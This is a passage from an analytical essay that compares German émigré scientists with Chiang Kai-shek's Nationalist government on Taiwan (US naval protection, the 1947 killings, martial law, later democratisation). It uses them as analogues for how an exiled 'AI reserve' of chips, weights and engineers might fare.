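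It is hard to say how much the treasures helped Chiang's state, which called itself the Republic of China. It kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, but more because of American support than because of the treasures. When the United States began to seek better relations with Beijing, other governments switched their votes, although the collection was still in Taipei.

### The sea and the American fleet

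The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and the Communists had a huge army but hardly any navy. In October 1949 they landed about 9,000 soldiers on Kinmen, a Nationalist-held island a few kilometres from the mainland, and lost nearly all of them because they could not bring reinforcements. But the sea alone might not have protected Taiwan. In the spring of 1950 the Communists captured Hainan, an island much larger than Kinmen, and they were preparing to invade Taiwan.

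The United States did not plan to stop the Communists from taking Taiwan. President Truman announced in January 1950 that he would not give the Nationalists military help, and American intelligence expected the island to fall that year. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, and two days later Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to prevent an attack on Taiwan. He changed his mind because the war in Korea had made the island useful to him, not because of Chiang's gold and engineers.

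The same order told the Nationalists to stop attacking the mainland. When the United States signed a defence treaty with them in 1954, Chiang's government agreed in an exchange of letters not to use force without American consent except in an emergency. In 1962, after a famine had killed tens of millions on the mainland, Chiang wanted to invade while the Communists were weak. President Kennedy refused to support him, and American diplomats told Beijing so.

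Chiang kept an army of about half a million men and continued to plan an invasion for years, but he never launched one. He died in Taipei in 1975. His government had survived because of the fleet, but the United States valued a secure Taiwan much more than his return to Nanjing. This fits the earlier argument that a host may want exiles strong enough to be useful but not strong enough to win.

### What the islanders paid

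Most of Taiwan's people had not chosen to host an exiled government. Mainland officials took over the island in 1945, and many of them were corrupt. After police beat a woman selling cigarettes in February 1947, islanders rose up across Taiwan. Chiang sent troops, who killed large numbers of people, many of them teachers, lawyers and other local leaders. A government-appointed commission later estimated that between 18,000 and 28,000 people died.

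The Nationalists imposed martial law on Taiwan in May 1949 and kept it until July 1987. Military courts imprisoned tens of thousands of people and executed several thousand, some of them communist agents but many not. The Nationalists justified this by citing the danger from the mainland and their plan to return there. Legislators elected on the mainland in 1947 and 1948 kept their seats for more than forty years because the government said it could not hold new elections until it had recovered their districts. Its claim to represent all of China therefore gave the government a reason not to let the people of Taiwan vote it out.

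The islanders eventually gained control of the state that had been set up over them. Taiwan elected an entirely new legislature in 1992 and its president in 1996, and in 2000 the Nationalists lost the presidency to a party founded largely by local opponents. The gold, the factories and the museum now belong to a democracy with no realistic plan to govern the mainland. This was a great gain for the people of Taiwan, though Chiang had moved these assets for a different purpose.

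A reserve of AI could harm its neighbours in a similar way. If an ousted government moved its data centres, weights and security forces to an island it still held, it would not have to negotiate with a host. But it would have the same surveillance and automated policing tools as the ruler at home, and the islanders might find it just as hard to remove.

### What the two cases can support

The table sets out the main differences between the two cases.

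| | Scientists from Germany | Nationalists on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the people and assets | Host governments, universities and companies | Chiang's government, though Washington could veto an invasion |
| Who benefited | The hosts, and the exiles through safety and careers | The exiled government, and later the people of Taiwan |
| Whether power at home changed hands | Yes, because Allied armies won the war | No |

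How much control the exiles had seems to have depended on what they had besides talent. The German scientists arrived one by one, without money, an army or a common organisation, so they had to accept whatever work their hosts offered. The Nationalists arrived as a government with its own troops and territory. An AI reserve made up of refugees would be more like the German scientists. Only a government that lost its capital but kept part of its country, with chips and engineers already there, would closely resemble the Nationalists.

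The Nationalists controlled more than the German exiles did, but they were no more successful at home. They faced an opponent with about seventy times as many people and could not cross the strait without American ships. The German exiles controlled almost nothing, yet the government that had expelled them fell within twelve years because it attacked countries strong enough to destroy it. A ruler's fall may depend more on whether he makes enemies of other powers than on what his exiled opponents control.

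Two cases are far too few to estimate how often exiles succeed. Suppose that exiled groups with valuable people or assets regain power through their own efforts with probability p. The chance that two independent groups both fail is

(1 − p)²

which is 25 percent if p is a half. It only drops below 5 percent when p is above about 78 percent, so two failures rule out little except the view that exiles nearly always win. The cases are also not a random sample. Historians have studied both closely because the people and treasures involved were exceptional, whereas exiled scientists who ended up driving taxis left fewer records.

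Taiwan shows that exiles can keep control of their assets instead of losing it to a foreign host, but also that they can have gold, skilled people and territory and still not return. The German case shows that a host can gain greatly from exiles without giving them any say over how it uses their work.

Other exiles did return, some of them to power. Krohn notes that the French scholars who taught at the New School during the war went home afterwards. Charles de Gaulle also went home, after his forces had fought alongside the Allied armies that liberated France. Ayatollah Khomeini flew from Paris to Tehran in February 1979, and Iran's army declared itself neutral ten days later. Both men returned without relying on better technology than their opponents had. De Gaulle had allies who could defeat the German army, and Khomeini had millions of supporters inside Iran and soldiers who were no longer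 willing to shoot at them. Khomeini's success is therefore weak evidence about how exiles would fare against a loyal automated army.
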